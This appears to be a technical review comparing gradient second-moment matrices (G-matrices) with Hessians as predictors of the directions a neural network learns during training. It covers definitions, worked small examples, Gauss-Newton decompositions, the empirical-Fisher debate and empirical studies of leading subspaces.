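# Gradient second-moment matrices (G-matrices) and Hessians as predictors of what neural networks learn

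## The two matrices and what counts as predicting a learned direction

A neural network computes outputs from inputs using adjustable numbers called parameters, or weights. Training changes these numbers in small steps to reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Each step is a move in a space with one dimension per parameter, which can mean millions or billions of dimensions, and researchers would like a short description of which directions in that space matter.

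The gradient second-moment matrix, or G-matrix, and the Hessian are the usual candidates for predicting what a neural network learns. The G-matrix measures how large the individual examples' gradients are along each direction in parameter space. The Hessian measures how sharply the average loss curves along each direction. Both often have a handful of eigenvalues much larger than the rest. People disagree about whether the corresponding eigenvectors show what the network is learning, partly because they interpret the question differently.

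### Definitions

The vector $\theta$ contains all $p$ parameters of the network, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$, which grows as the network's output on that example gets worse. Most of the relevant experiments use classifiers, which output a probability for each possible label. Their usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability on the correct label. The average loss over $n$ examples is $L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_i \ell_i(\theta)$.

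The per-example gradient $g_i=\nabla \ell_i(\theta)$ is the vector of derivatives of example $i$'s loss with respect to the parameters $\theta$, and $\bar g$ is the average of the $g_i$. Gradient descent replaces $\theta$ by $\theta-\eta\bar g$, where the learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size. Computing $\bar g$ over a large data set at every step takes too long, so practitioners use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates $\bar g$ from a small random batch of examples.

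The matrices are then

$$G=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n g_i g_i^\top,\qquad \Sigma=G-\bar g\,\bar g^\top,\qquad H=\nabla^2 L(\theta).$$

Each $g_ig_i^\top$ is a $p\times p$ table of the pairwise products of one gradient's entries. $\Sigma$ is the gradient covariance, and the Hessian $H$ holds the second derivatives of the average loss. *Spectral Alignment of Stochastic Gradient Descent for High-Dimensional Classification Tasks* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues, 2023) uses the name "G-matrix", and *Hessian based analysis of SGD for Deep Nets* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2019) calls the same object the second moment of the gradients. Several other papers use $G$ for a different matrix, the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian.

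An eigenvector of a symmetric matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. For a unit eigenvector $v$ of a matrix $M$, the eigenvalue equals $v^\top M v$, which makes the eigenvalues of both matrices easy to interpret.

For the G-matrix, $v^\top G v=\frac1n\sum_i (g_i\cdot v)^2$, which is the mean squared size of the gradients along $v$. This can't be negative, so G has no negative eigenvalues. A large eigenvalue usually means that the gradients vary strongly along $v$, with $g_i\cdot v$ positive for some examples and negative for others. It could also arise because $g_i\cdot v$ has the same sign for every example, and $\Sigma$ removes that common part. G and $\Sigma$ differ little wherever the mean gradient is small, which seems to be common. In *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance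 Matrix*, Liao and Kyrillidis (2026) found in two small image classifiers that the full gradient was usually much shorter than the average gradient of a single class.

For the Hessian, $v^\top H v$ is the second derivative of the loss along $v$. The loss curves strongly upwards along an eigenvector with a large positive eigenvalue, as it does across a steep valley, and downwards along one with a negative eigenvalue. According to *Chapter 2* of Grosse's 2021 lecture notes on neural-network training, large negative eigenvalues typically disappear early because the optimiser descends quickly along those directions. That leaves some large positive eigenvalues, some small ones of either sign, and a great many zeros, since many changes to the weights of a big network don't affect the loss.

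### Two parameters, by hand

Take a model that predicts $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, use the loss $\frac12(\text{prediction}-\text{target})^2$, and set both weights to 1. Example A has input $(2,0)$ and target 2, so the prediction is exactly right. Example B has input $(0,1)$ and target $-2$, so the prediction is 1 and the error is 3. With this loss, each gradient is the error times the input, which gives $g_A=(0,0)$ and $g_B=(0,3)$. Each example's contribution to the Hessian is the outer product of its input with itself, whatever the error. Averaging over the two examples,

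$$G=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&4.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad \Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&2.25\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The leading eigenvector of G lies along the $w_2$ axis and that of H lies along the $w_1$ axis, so the two are perpendicular. They differ because the model already fits example A, which therefore contributes curvature but no gradient. The next step of gradient descent runs entirely along $w_2$, where there is still an error to fix, so G's leading direction predicts it exactly and H's is perpendicular to it. The definitions don't require the two matrices to agree, so any agreement between them needs an explanation.

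Now let the prediction be $abx$, a two-layer network with a single unit in each layer. Set $a=b=1$ and use two examples, both with $x=1$, with targets 1 and $-1$. The errors are 0 and 2, the gradients are $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$, and the average loss works out to $\frac12(a^2b^2+1)$. So

$$G=\begin{pmatrix}2&2\\2&2\end{pmatrix},\qquad H=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

In this example, both matrices have their largest eigenvalue along $(1,1)$, 4 for G and 3 for H. Along $(1,-1)$, G has eigenvalue 0 and H has eigenvalue $-1$, so G doesn't capture the downward curvature in that direction.

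### Bulk, outliers and the leading subspace

In a real network, the whole list of eigenvalues, called the *spectrum*, is of interest. Most eigenvalues typically lie close together near zero and form the *bulk*, while a few *outliers* lie clearly apart from it. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) reports that the number of Hessian outliers is roughly the number of classes in the classification problem.

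Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, checked that the number of large eigenvalues depends on the labels and has little to do with the images. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they found ten large eigenvalues. There were two when they relabelled the digits as odd or even, and ten again when they shuffled the labels at random, so that the network could only memorise them. A clean set of outlier eigenvalues can therefore appear even when there is no real pattern behind the labels.

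The pattern of a few outliers, one per class, is a result about classifiers with few classes. In a language model with 150 million parameters, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026, *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*) found that the spectrum often splits into a head, whose size depends on the vocabulary (8,192 tokens in their model), and a long tail that falls off as a power law. The pattern can fail even in classifiers with few classes. Liao and Kyrillidis saw the clear gap between outliers and bulk vanish in both H and the gradient covariance of a three-layer image classifier with batch normalisation, which rescales a network's internal signals within each batch.

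The *leading subspace* of a matrix is the span of the $k$ eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues in absolute value. For classifiers, $k$ is usually the number of classes or one less. Researchers prefer to compare subspaces rather than single eigenvectors because individual eigenvectors sometimes rotate quickly inside a subspace that hardly moves, as Gur-Ari and colleagues noticed.

To ask whether a vector $v$, such as an update or the weights themselves, lies in a subspace $B$, one measures its *alignment*

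$$\rho(v,B)=\frac{\|P_Bv\|}{\|v\|},$$

where $P_B v$ is the projection of $v$ onto $B$. The value is 1 if $v$ lies in $B$ and 0 if it is perpendicular to it. A random direction among a million parameters has an alignment of only about 0.003 with a fixed ten-dimensional subspace, so even 0.1 is far above chance. Some papers report the square of this ratio instead, which makes the same measurement look smaller: an alignment of 0.7 becomes a fraction of 0.49. Gur-Ari and colleagues do so, and so does *A Systematic Analysis of a Small Optimal Subspace for Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026), under the name "gradient energy". The latter work also questions the usual ranking. It orders the Hessian's eigenvectors by how much of the gradient each one carries and ignores the size of the eigenvalue. In the linear example above, that rule would pick the $w_2$ axis, the direction of weaker curvature,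 because the whole gradient lies there.

*Principal angles* measure how closely two subspaces align. The first is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest one possible using vectors perpendicular to those already chosen, and there are as many angles as the smaller subspace has dimensions. Their cosines can be computed as the singular values of $U^\top V$, where the columns of $U$ and $V$ are orthonormal bases of the two subspaces.

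Li and colleagues tracked the first fifteen such cosines between H and G on MNIST, CIFAR-10, and synthetic Gaussian data, each with ten classes. The first ten cosines quickly rose to nearly 1 and stayed there. In one MNIST run all fifteen remained high, even though the eigenvalues of G beyond the tenth were much smaller than the first ten. A high cosine alone therefore doesn't show that a direction matters.

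Other papers combine the principal angles into a single "overlap", the average of their squared cosines. Liao and Kyrillidis found an overlap near 1 between the nine leading directions of H and those of the gradient covariance in two small ten-class networks. Intermediate values are harder to interpret, because an overlap of 0.5 could mean that the subspaces share half their directions exactly or that every angle is 45 degrees.

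### Finding eigenvectors without the matrix

For a network with a million parameters, each of these matrices would have a trillion entries, so nobody stores them. Multiplying H by a chosen vector $v$, however, takes little compute. Gur-Ari and colleagues compute $\nabla L\cdot v$ and then take its gradient with $v$ held fixed, and the result is exactly $Hv$. If one repeatedly multiplies a random vector by H, the component along the eigenvector whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value grows fastest and eventually dominates. The Lanczos method makes better use of the same products by assembling them into a small matrix whose eigenvalues approximate the extreme eigenvalues of H.

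Granziol and Juarev (2026), in *Hessian Spectral Analysis at Foundation Model Scale*, ran Lanczos on language models with up to 100 billion parameters. They approximate $Hv$ by the difference between the gradients at $\theta+\varepsilon v$ and $\theta-\varepsilon v$, divided by $2\varepsilon$, so each product takes about as much computation as two gradients. They put the typical error at around $10^{-5}$ in 32-bit arithmetic and around $10^{-2}$ in the 16-bit bfloat16 format.

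For G, we can compute the non-zero eigenvalues and their eigenvectors from a much smaller matrix. Let $A$ be the $p\times n$ matrix whose columns are the per-example gradients divided by $\sqrt n$. Then $G=AA^\top$, and the $n\times n$ Gram matrix $A^\top A$ has the same non-zero eigenvalues. Its entries are scaled inner products between pairs of gradients. If $u$ is a unit eigenvector of the Gram matrix with eigenvalue $\lambda>0$, then $Au/\sqrt\lambda$ is a unit eigenvector of G with the same eigenvalue. *ViViT* (Dangel, Tatzel and Hennig, 2021) derived this for the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, and the same algebra applies to G. With a thousand examples, we only need to decompose a thousand-by-thousand matrix, however large the network is. G therefore has at most $n$ non-zero eigenvalues, so a G-matrix computed from a small batch will look low-dimensional whatever the network has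 learned.

### Four things "predicts" can mean

In the most immediate sense, the leading subspace predicts what a network learns if the gradient, and with it the next update, lies almost entirely in that subspace. Gur-Ari and colleagues reported this for the Hessian. In several image classifiers, the fraction of the gradient's squared norm inside the leading subspace started small and climbed close to 1 early in training. They argued from this that learning may happen in the subspace. To first order, a gradient step changes the loss by $-\eta\|\bar g\|^2$, so a step that keeps only the part of $\bar g$ inside the subspace should lower the loss nearly as much. As they acknowledge, the argument assumes that the first-order approximation is good enough, and much of the later disagreement is about whether it is.

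A different claim is that the weights end up in the subspace. Ben Arous and colleagues proved results of this kind, in which the alignment of the weight vector approaches 1. This claim can fail even when the updates align with the subspace. For example, if a hundred steps alternate between $+1$ and $-1$ along a steep axis while each also moves $0.1$ along a flat one, every update has an alignment of 0.995 with the steep axis. But the alternating moves cancel, so the weights make a net move of 10 units along the flat axis and none along the steep one.

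Predicting a learned direction can also mean identifying a subspace that is necessary for reducing the loss. Testing this requires removing part of each update and checking whether training still works, because measuring angles can't show whether the subspace is necessary. *BSFA* (2025), which proposes a way to speed up training, starts from the observation that updates confined to the bulk can still reduce the training loss.

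The most ambitious reading is that each eigenvector corresponds to a feature, a recognisable property of the data that the network uses. Gur-Ari and colleagues raised this possibility and left it open. They found that the leading Hessian eigenvector of a small network spreads over all its layers, so it doesn't reflect only the final layer.

A direction is *learned* if training moves the weights along it and the trained network's predictions depend on that movement. Finding the weights in the leading subspace is evidence only of the movement, and showing that predictions depend on it requires a separate test. Finding the next update in that subspace may not establish either condition.

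Researchers disagree about which of these claims hold, and they take roughly three views. The first is that training follows leading directions that G and H share. Ben Arous and colleagues proved a version of this for two kinds of classification problem. The second is that movement in the leading directions is mostly oscillation, while the loss falls through movement in the bulk. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* fits this view, since it argues that the leading subspace explains changes in curvature better than it explains progress. The third is that the two matrices play separate roles, with gradients and curvature mattering at different stages of learning. This has some support from *Local geometry of high-dimensional mixture models*, in which Ben Arous, Gheissari and colleagues (2025) found that even in a simple classifier the spectra of G and H differ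 substantially and go through separate transitions.

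## How the gradient second moment relates to the Hessian

In the two small examples above, the leading directions of G and H were perpendicular in the linear model and the same in the two-layer model. Both results follow from the chain rule, which splits the Hessian into a part made of first derivatives, much like G, and a remainder made of second derivatives. There are two useful places to make this split, and much of the disagreement about whether G can replace H is about the size of the remainder.

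### Splitting at the predicted probability

Cross-entropy is a log-loss: $\ell_i=-\log p_i$, where $p_i$ is the probability the network gives to the true label of example $i$. Differentiating once gives

$$g_i=\nabla\ell_i=-\frac{\nabla p_i}{p_i}.$$

Differentiating again with the quotient rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla^2\ell_i=\frac{\nabla p_i\,\nabla p_i^\top}{p_i^2}-\frac{\nabla^2p_i}{p_i}=g_ig_i^\top-\frac{\nabla^2p_i}{p_i}.$$

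The two minus signs in $g_ig_i^\top$ cancel, which is why it equals the first term. Averaging over the examples,

$$H=G-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\frac{\nabla^2p_i}{p_i}.$$

*A Walk with SGD* (2018) gives this derivation in full, and Li and colleagues start their comparison of the two matrices from it. The identity holds exactly for any data, at any point in training where the second derivatives exist. G and H therefore differ only by the last term, which need not be small. If the network fits an example perfectly, that example's gradient is zero, so its contribution to H comes entirely from the last term.

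### Splitting at the network's outputs

A classifier computes one number per class, called a logit, and turns the logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates them and rescales the results to sum to 1. Let $f_i$ be the vector of outputs on example $i$ (the logits, for a classifier), and let $J_i$ be the matrix of their derivatives, with a row for each output and a column for each parameter. The residual $r_i$ and the matrix $A_i$ are the first and second derivatives of the loss with respect to the outputs.

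By the chain rule, $g_i=J_i^\top r_i$. Both factors depend on the parameters, so differentiating again gives one term for the change in $r_i$ and another for the change in $J_i$:

$$H=\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top A_iJ_i+\frac1n\sum_i\sum_c r_{i,c}\,\nabla^2 f_{i,c}.$$

The first sum is the *Gauss-Newton part*. The second sum weights the curvature of each output $c$ by its residual, so it is zero if the outputs are linear in the parameters or if every residual is zero. This decomposition holds for any twice-differentiable loss, not only log-loss. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann call the two sums the outer-product Hessian and the functional Hessian in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*.

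In the same notation,

$$G=\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top\, r_ir_i^\top J_i.$$

G and the Gauss-Newton part put different matrices, $r_ir_i^\top$ and $A_i$, between the same derivatives $J_i$. These common derivatives are the main structural reason to expect G and the Gauss-Newton part to share leading directions. If moving the weights along $v$ barely changes any output, then $J_iv$ is small for every example, and G and the Gauss-Newton part both have a small value along $v$. If the move strongly changes many outputs, both values tend to be large. G and the Gauss-Newton part can still differ, because $r_ir_i^\top$ and $A_i$ determine how much each example counts and can weight the examples differently.

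The two-layer model shows each piece. Its prediction is $abx$, and at $a=b=1$ with $x=1$ the output has derivatives $(1,1)$ on both examples. The residuals are 0 and 2, and the only non-zero second derivatives of $ab$ are the mixed ones, so

$$H=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+1\cdot\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\2&1\end{pmatrix},$$

where the factor 1 is the average residual. G is exactly twice the Gauss-Newton part. The Hessian's negative eigenvalue comes entirely from the remainder.

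Both identities apply the chain rule to the loss, but one treats the loss as a function of the predicted probability and the other as a function of the outputs. This choice affects whether the remainder can disappear. The remainder contains second derivatives of the probability multiplied by $-1/p_i$, whose size is at least 1, in the first case, and second derivatives of the outputs multiplied by residuals, which training can push towards zero, in the second.

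### When G and H are equal in expectation

Suppose we replace each true label with one drawn at random from the network's own predicted probabilities. Label $y$ then comes up with probability $p(y)$, which cancels the denominator in the remainder of the first identity:

$$\sum_y p(y)\,\frac{\nabla^2p(y)}{p(y)}=\nabla^2\sum_y p(y)=\nabla^2\,1=0.$$

With such labels, G and H have the same expected value, the *Fisher information* F. For cross-entropy, F also equals the Gauss-Newton part. The residual $r$ is $\mathbf p-e_y$, where $\mathbf p$ is the vector of predicted probabilities and $e_y$ has a 1 in position $y$ and zeros elsewhere. The average of $r r^\top$ over labels drawn from $\mathbf p$ is $\mathrm{diag}(\mathbf p)-\mathbf p\mathbf p^\top$, which is $A$. Since $A$ doesn't depend on the label, the Gauss-Newton part is the same whatever the real labels are.

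G uses the real labels, so it is not a sample estimate of F. For each input, G uses the one label in the data set, while F averages over the network's predicted distribution of labels. *Deterministic Bounds and Random Estimates of Metric Tensors on Neuromanifolds* (Sun, 2026) shows how far apart the two can be. The difference is largest when the network is almost certain of one class but the label is another. Then $A$ is close to zero while $rr^\top$ has a norm close to 2, so one such example can add a lot to G and almost nothing to F.

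Averaging over many examples can fix this if the labels are random given the inputs and the model has learned the right probabilities, because G then approaches F as the data set grows. *On the interplay between noise and curvature and its effect on optimization* (Thomas, Pedregosa and colleagues, 2019) shows that the squared distance between G and H is at most a constant times the chi-squared divergence between the data's distribution and the model's. That divergence has the model's probability in the denominator, so it can be huge if the model gives a tiny probability to even one outcome that occurs. A low training loss therefore doesn't guarantee that G and H are close.

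The condition is harder to meet on a training set. *On the Superlinear Relationship between SGD Noise Covariance and Loss Landscape Curvature* (Zhang, Yang and Tu, 2026) points out that each training input comes with one fixed label. To match the data exactly, the network would have to give that label a probability of 1, which softmax reaches only when the weights are infinite. A network with finite weights therefore can't match the data exactly on any single example, but one that has seen a lot of data and is too small to memorise the labels could still match it approximately on average.

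### Squared loss

With one output and the loss $\frac12r_i^2$, we have $A_i=1$, and the two matrices are

$$G=\frac1n\sum_i r_i^2\,J_i^\top J_i,\qquad \text{Gauss-Newton part}=\frac1n\sum_i J_i^\top J_i.$$

If the sizes of the residuals have nothing to do with the output derivatives, the average of the product is roughly the product of the averages. The mean of $r_i^2$ is twice the loss, so

$$G\approx 2L\times\text{Gauss-Newton part}.$$

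In that case the two have the same eigenvectors, and a single factor relates all their eigenvalues. The factor has to contain the loss. As Zhang and colleagues observe, H and G have different units: multiplying the loss by 10 multiplies H by 10 and G by 100, so no fixed constant of proportionality could work for both scales. (Log-loss escapes the problem because the logarithm of a probability has a fixed scale.)

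The assumption about residuals fails badly in the linear example from the previous section, where the input with the smaller derivatives had all the error. Twice the loss is 4.5, so the approximation predicts diagonal entries of 9 and 2.25 for G, but the actual entries are 0 and 4.5. In the two-layer example, both inputs had identical derivatives, and the approximation was exact.

With several outputs, the residuals also need to be about equally large in every output direction. Thomas and colleagues give the counterexample of estimating the centre of a cloud of points by minimising half the average squared distance to them. Every point contributes the identity matrix to H, so H has no leading direction. At the minimum, G is the covariance matrix of the cloud, which has a clear leading direction if the cloud is elongated. Collecting more points doesn't make G approach H.

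*Strength of Minibatch Noise in SGD* (2021) shows that, near a minimum of the squared loss, the covariance of the gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian if there is no weight penalty, and that a penalty adds a rank-one term. This term arises because the mean gradient of $L$ is $-\beta\theta$ rather than zero at a minimum of $L+\frac12\beta\|\theta\|^2$. The gradient covariance $\Sigma$ therefore differs from G by $\beta^2\theta\theta^\top$, which is non-zero only in the direction of the weights $\theta$. When the penalty is strong, it matters whether a paper reports $\Sigma$ or G.

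### Three inputs in logistic regression

Binary logistic regression is small enough to work through completely. The labels are 0 and 1, the single output is $w\cdot x$, and the predicted probability of label 1 is $p=1/(1+e^{-w\cdot x})$. The output is linear in the weights, so H is equal to its Gauss-Newton part. Li and colleagues list the results:

$$H=\frac1n\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,x_ix_i^\top,\qquad G=\frac1n\sum_i (y_i-p_i)^2\,x_ix_i^\top.$$

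Each example adds $x_ix_i^\top$ to both H and G, weighted by $q(1-q)$ in H and $(1-q)^2$ in G, where $q$ is the probability the model assigns to the true label.

Suppose three inputs have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and the model gives their true labels probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1.

| Input | Probability of true label | Weight in H | Weight in G |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
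| $x_2$ | 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| $x_3$ | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.81 |

Because the inputs are orthogonal, they are the eigenvectors of both matrices, and the eigenvalues are the weights divided by 3. The largest eigenvalue of H is along $x_2$, the input with the least certain prediction, while the largest eigenvalue of G is along $x_3$, the input the model gets badly wrong. The top eigenvectors of H and G are therefore perpendicular, even though the top three eigenvectors of each matrix span the same subspace.

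H gives $x_1$ and $x_3$ equal weight because $p(1-p)$ depends only on how uncertain the prediction is. The next gradient step also depends on whether the prediction is right, and its components along the three inputs are in the ratio 0.1 to 0.4 to 0.9. Its alignment is therefore 0.91 with the leading eigenvector of G and 0.40 with that of H.

Both weights are 0.25 for either label when $p$ is one half. Logistic regression with all parameters initialized to zero therefore starts with $G=H$, and the matrices begin to differ as the predictions become more confident. In a binary classifier with hidden layers, predictions of one half make $G$ equal only to the Gauss-Newton part of $H$, so $G$ and $H$ can still differ by the residual-weighted remainder.

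### Why G shrinks faster as the data are fitted

When $q$, the probability of the true label, is close to 1, the weight in H is about $1-q$ and the weight in G is $(1-q)^2$. If $q$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the weight in H falls by a factor of about nine, from 0.09 to 0.0099, while the weight in G falls by a factor of 100, from 0.01 to 0.0001. The contrast is sharper with squared loss, because G shrinks with the residuals while the Gauss-Newton part of H doesn't contain them. In linear regression with more parameters than examples, fitting the data perfectly makes G zero but leaves H unchanged.

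Li and colleagues saw similar behaviour in networks when they trained classifiers on clusters of Gaussian points with 15% of the labels randomised. At convergence G still had a handful of non-trivial eigenvalues, but these were at least ten times smaller than the top eigenvalues of H. The same happened on MNIST and CIFAR-10. By the first identity, the average of $\nabla^2p_i/p_i$ must approach $-H$ as G vanishes. This contradicts a common claim that this average vanishes near a minimum, leaving H and G nearly equal.

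The claim that gradient noise is proportional to the Hessian near convergence is still in use. *Stochastic learning flow* (2026) derives it by assuming that the model's distribution nearly matches the data's. The derivation is correct given that assumption, but it doesn't apply to a network that has memorised its training labels.

G's leading subspace can change as G shrinks because examples lose weight at different rates. If they all shrank by the same factor, G's eigenvectors would stay the same. An example whose correct-label probability rises from 0.9 to 0.99 loses 99% of its weight in G, so the few examples that the model still gets wrong can dominate G's leading directions while H continues to reflect many others.

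A few confident mistakes can also make G larger than H. In the three-input example, the G weights add up to 0.98 and the H weights to 0.42. This may be why Thomas and colleagues, unlike Li and colleagues, found that G was larger. Thomas and colleagues had reduced their images to 7 by 7 grey pixels, which makes classification harder and confident mistakes more likely.

### Warnings against using G as a measure of curvature

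Machine-learning papers often call G the "empirical Fisher", and many optimisers use it or its diagonal as a *preconditioner*, meaning that they multiply the gradient by the inverse of the matrix, or of its square root, before taking a step. Newton's method uses the inverse of H, which makes steps shorter where the loss curves sharply and longer where it is flat. Natural gradient descent uses the inverse of F. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) argued that the empirical Fisher is considerably less useful than F as a curvature matrix.

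Kunstner, Balles and Hennig (2019), in *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent*, made the fullest case against using G to approximate the Hessian. They agree with defenders of G that it fits the formal definition of a Gauss-Newton matrix if the loss is split at the predicted probability $p_i$. But people usually trust a Gauss-Newton matrix because the part of the Hessian it ignores vanishes as the fit improves. With this split, the ignored part contains a factor of $1/p_i$, which never goes to zero. They propose using the name "Gauss-Newton" only for splits where the ignored part can vanish.

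Another defence was that G approaches F near a minimum. Kunstner and colleagues reply that this holds only if the model can represent the true probabilities and there is enough data relative to the model's capacity. They fitted logistic regression to data that violated its assumption of equal class covariances, and found that G could approximate F poorly even at the minimum with a large sample. The misspecified models were at least 85% accurate, compared with 73% for the correctly specified one, so good accuracy does not show that the approximation holds.

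They found further problems far from a minimum. G grows with the square of the gradients, so multiplying a gradient by the inverse of G tends to produce smaller steps when gradients are larger. They also compared preconditioning with G and with F for linear models on three small data sets. G was a good substitute for F on one of them, a1a, but on the Boston regression data the two updates sometimes pointed in nearly opposite directions.

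Thomas and colleagues object to calling G the empirical Fisher, but their measurements support the name more than their argument would suggest. They trained five kinds of small model on three image data sets, computed G, F and H in full, and compared them by cosine similarity, treating each matrix as one long vector. H was not aligned with G or F at the start of training, but all three soon became very similar by this measure. F and H were also close in scale, while G differed in scale from both.

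A wrong scale is a serious defect in an optimiser, but it doesn't matter when predicting leading directions. The cosine mostly compares the largest eigenvalues and their eigenvectors, so it suits this purpose even though it measures little about the bulk. It can also detect the kind of reordering that logistic regression allows, as in the three-input example, where it is only 0.50. The warnings show that G and H aren't guaranteed to agree, but not that their leading directions usually disagree in trained image classifiers.

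### Replies and reasons for using G anyway

Few people have responded to this criticism by defending G as an approximation to H. Most use G for other purposes, such as measuring gradient noise or parameter importance, which don't require it to resemble H. Kunstner and colleagues themselves suggest that G works in practice because it measures gradient noise, so dividing by it shortens the steps in directions where gradients vary between examples. *Fishers for Free?* (2025) acknowledges the warnings about optimisation but still uses G to measure how important each parameter is. *Less is MoE* (2026), which is about removing parts of language models, does the same because G's diagonal entries relate to the first-order change in loss from a small change in each parameter.

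Another reason for the empirical Fisher's popularity is that it takes less computation, according to *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025). Kunstner and colleagues reject this justification, since drawing one label per example from the model's predictions gives an unbiased estimate of F with the same amount of computation. Sun adds that sampling estimates of F can be extremely noisy if a few inputs are extreme, and proposes a random estimate with bounded variance that takes one additional backward pass.

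It's also unclear whether H is the right standard. *Error whitening* (2026) notes that descent with the Gauss-Newton matrix has repeatedly outperformed Newton's method, and argues against seeing that matrix as a mere approximation to the Hessian. If that's right, a matrix that differs from H isn't necessarily worse for choosing descent steps.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

The main evidence for a shared subspace is the overlap that Li and colleagues measured between the leading subspaces. They concluded that Fisher information alone can't explain this overlap. Researchers have since looked for explanations that don't require the model to match the data.

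Zhang and colleagues wrote the gradient covariance in the basis of the Hessian's eigenvectors. If the two matrices had the same eigenvectors, every off-diagonal entry would be zero. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the average off-diagonal correlation among the top 100 directions was about 0.066, compared with about 0.2 after they rotated the covariance at random. The eigenvectors therefore matched approximately. However, a standard test of whether two matrices share eigenvectors, the size of $\Sigma H-H\Sigma$, sometimes showed worse agreement for the original covariance than for the randomly rotated one, because it gives extra weight to errors between directions with very different curvature.

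One explanation considers pairs of similar examples in the same class. Replacing one example with its partner has the same effect on a layer as slightly changing the weights, so the difference between the two examples' gradients is roughly a single example's Hessian, $h$, times that weight change. If such changes are about equally likely in all directions, the gradient covariance is proportional to the average of $h^2$, while the Hessian of the full loss, H, is the average of $h$. The argument applies only when the pairs are close together and the network is late in training.

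In theory, the gradient covariance along a Hessian eigenvector should grow as the eigenvalue to some power between 1 and 2. In single fully connected layers, the measured exponent was close to 1 for squared loss, as the "twice the loss" approximation suggests, and up to about 1.4 for cross-entropy. With an exponent of 1.4, if one eigenvalue is ten times another, the covariance along its eigenvector is about 25 times as large. Replacing each example's largest curvature with the average over examples changed the exponent little for squared loss but brought it down towards 1 for cross-entropy. So under cross-entropy, the examples with the strongest curvature also tend to line up with the leading directions of the Hessian.

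Results in other settings also suggest that the gradient second moment is related to the Hessian. *When and How SignSGD Outperforms SGD* (2026) proves that, in its theoretical model, the noise variance in every direction is proportional to the curvature, up to constants. *Accelerating LLM Pre-Training through Flat-Direction Dynamics Enhancement* (2026) found that, for individual weight matrices in language models, the leading right singular directions of the gradient covered the leading Hessian directions well, but the left ones did so only to some extent. Each comparison was within a single weight matrix, so it isn't evidence about the leading subspace of a whole language model.

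Some agreement between the G-matrix and the Hessian may have nothing to do with learning. Bernacchia's *Global curvature for second-order optimization of neural networks* averaged the Hessian and the gradient covariance over 10,000 randomly initialised networks with 75 parameters each, and the two averages seemed to have identical structure. The proposed cause is symmetry, since swapping hidden units within a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. This restricts the form of both averages, but not the values in them. A match at initialisation therefore needs to be compared with a baseline before it is treated as evidence of what the network will learn.

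Liao and Kyrillidis give a more concrete account for trained classifiers, based on the classes. They split the gradient covariance into variation between the classes' average gradients and variation within each class. With $C$ classes, the differences between the class averages and the overall average span at most $C-1$ dimensions. In the two small networks where the leading subspaces of $\Sigma$ and H nearly coincided, this span matched the top $C-1$ directions of $\Sigma$ almost perfectly throughout training. In the network with batch normalisation, the span's overlap with the leading subspace of H was only about 0.6. The match with $\Sigma$ follows from the algebra whenever classes vary much more between them than within them. Liao and Kyrillidis connect the span to H through earlier work on the Hessian's class structure, but do not give a full theoretical justification.

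## The view that training follows the shared leading directions

Between 2016 and 2020, several groups studying image classifiers argued that a network learns within a small set of directions, roughly one per class, and that these are the leading directions of both H and G. The earliest arguments were based only on the Hessian.

### Outliers that follow the data

Sagun and Bottou (2016), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, compared Hessians before and after training. They concluded that the bulk of the spectrum reflects how many more parameters the network has than the task needs (its over-parametrisation), while the eigenvalues at the edge depend on the input data.

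Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017) varied the data and the network separately in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*. They drew points from 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 Gaussian clusters, treated each cluster as a class, and trained small ReLU networks on them with SGD. After training, a visible gap separated the Hessian's largest eigenvalues from the rest, and the number above the gap equaled the number of classes. They then kept the data fixed at 1,000 MNIST digits and widened the hidden layer from 10 units to 70. The large eigenvalues stayed much the same, so the extra parameters had added eigenvalues to the bulk below the gap.

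Their explanation relied on the Gauss-Newton part of the Hessian, which is a sum of contributions from the individual examples. If the examples of a class resemble each other, their contributions nearly coincide, leaving only about one direction per class. They justified ignoring the rest of the Hessian by noting that negative eigenvalues can come only from that part, and that after training these were orders of magnitude smaller than the outliers.

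### How much of the gradient lies in the leading subspace

Gur-Ari and colleagues showed in 2018 that training uses the outlier directions, which the earlier work had not shown. They trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 100 units on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, they trained a small convolutional network and ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. They used SGD for training but measured the gradient and the Hessian on the whole training set. In the MNIST network at initialisation, the Hessian's twenty leading eigenvectors together accounted for 20% of the gradient's squared length. After 50 steps, the first ten accounted for 93% (an alignment of 0.96) and the next ten for 1%.

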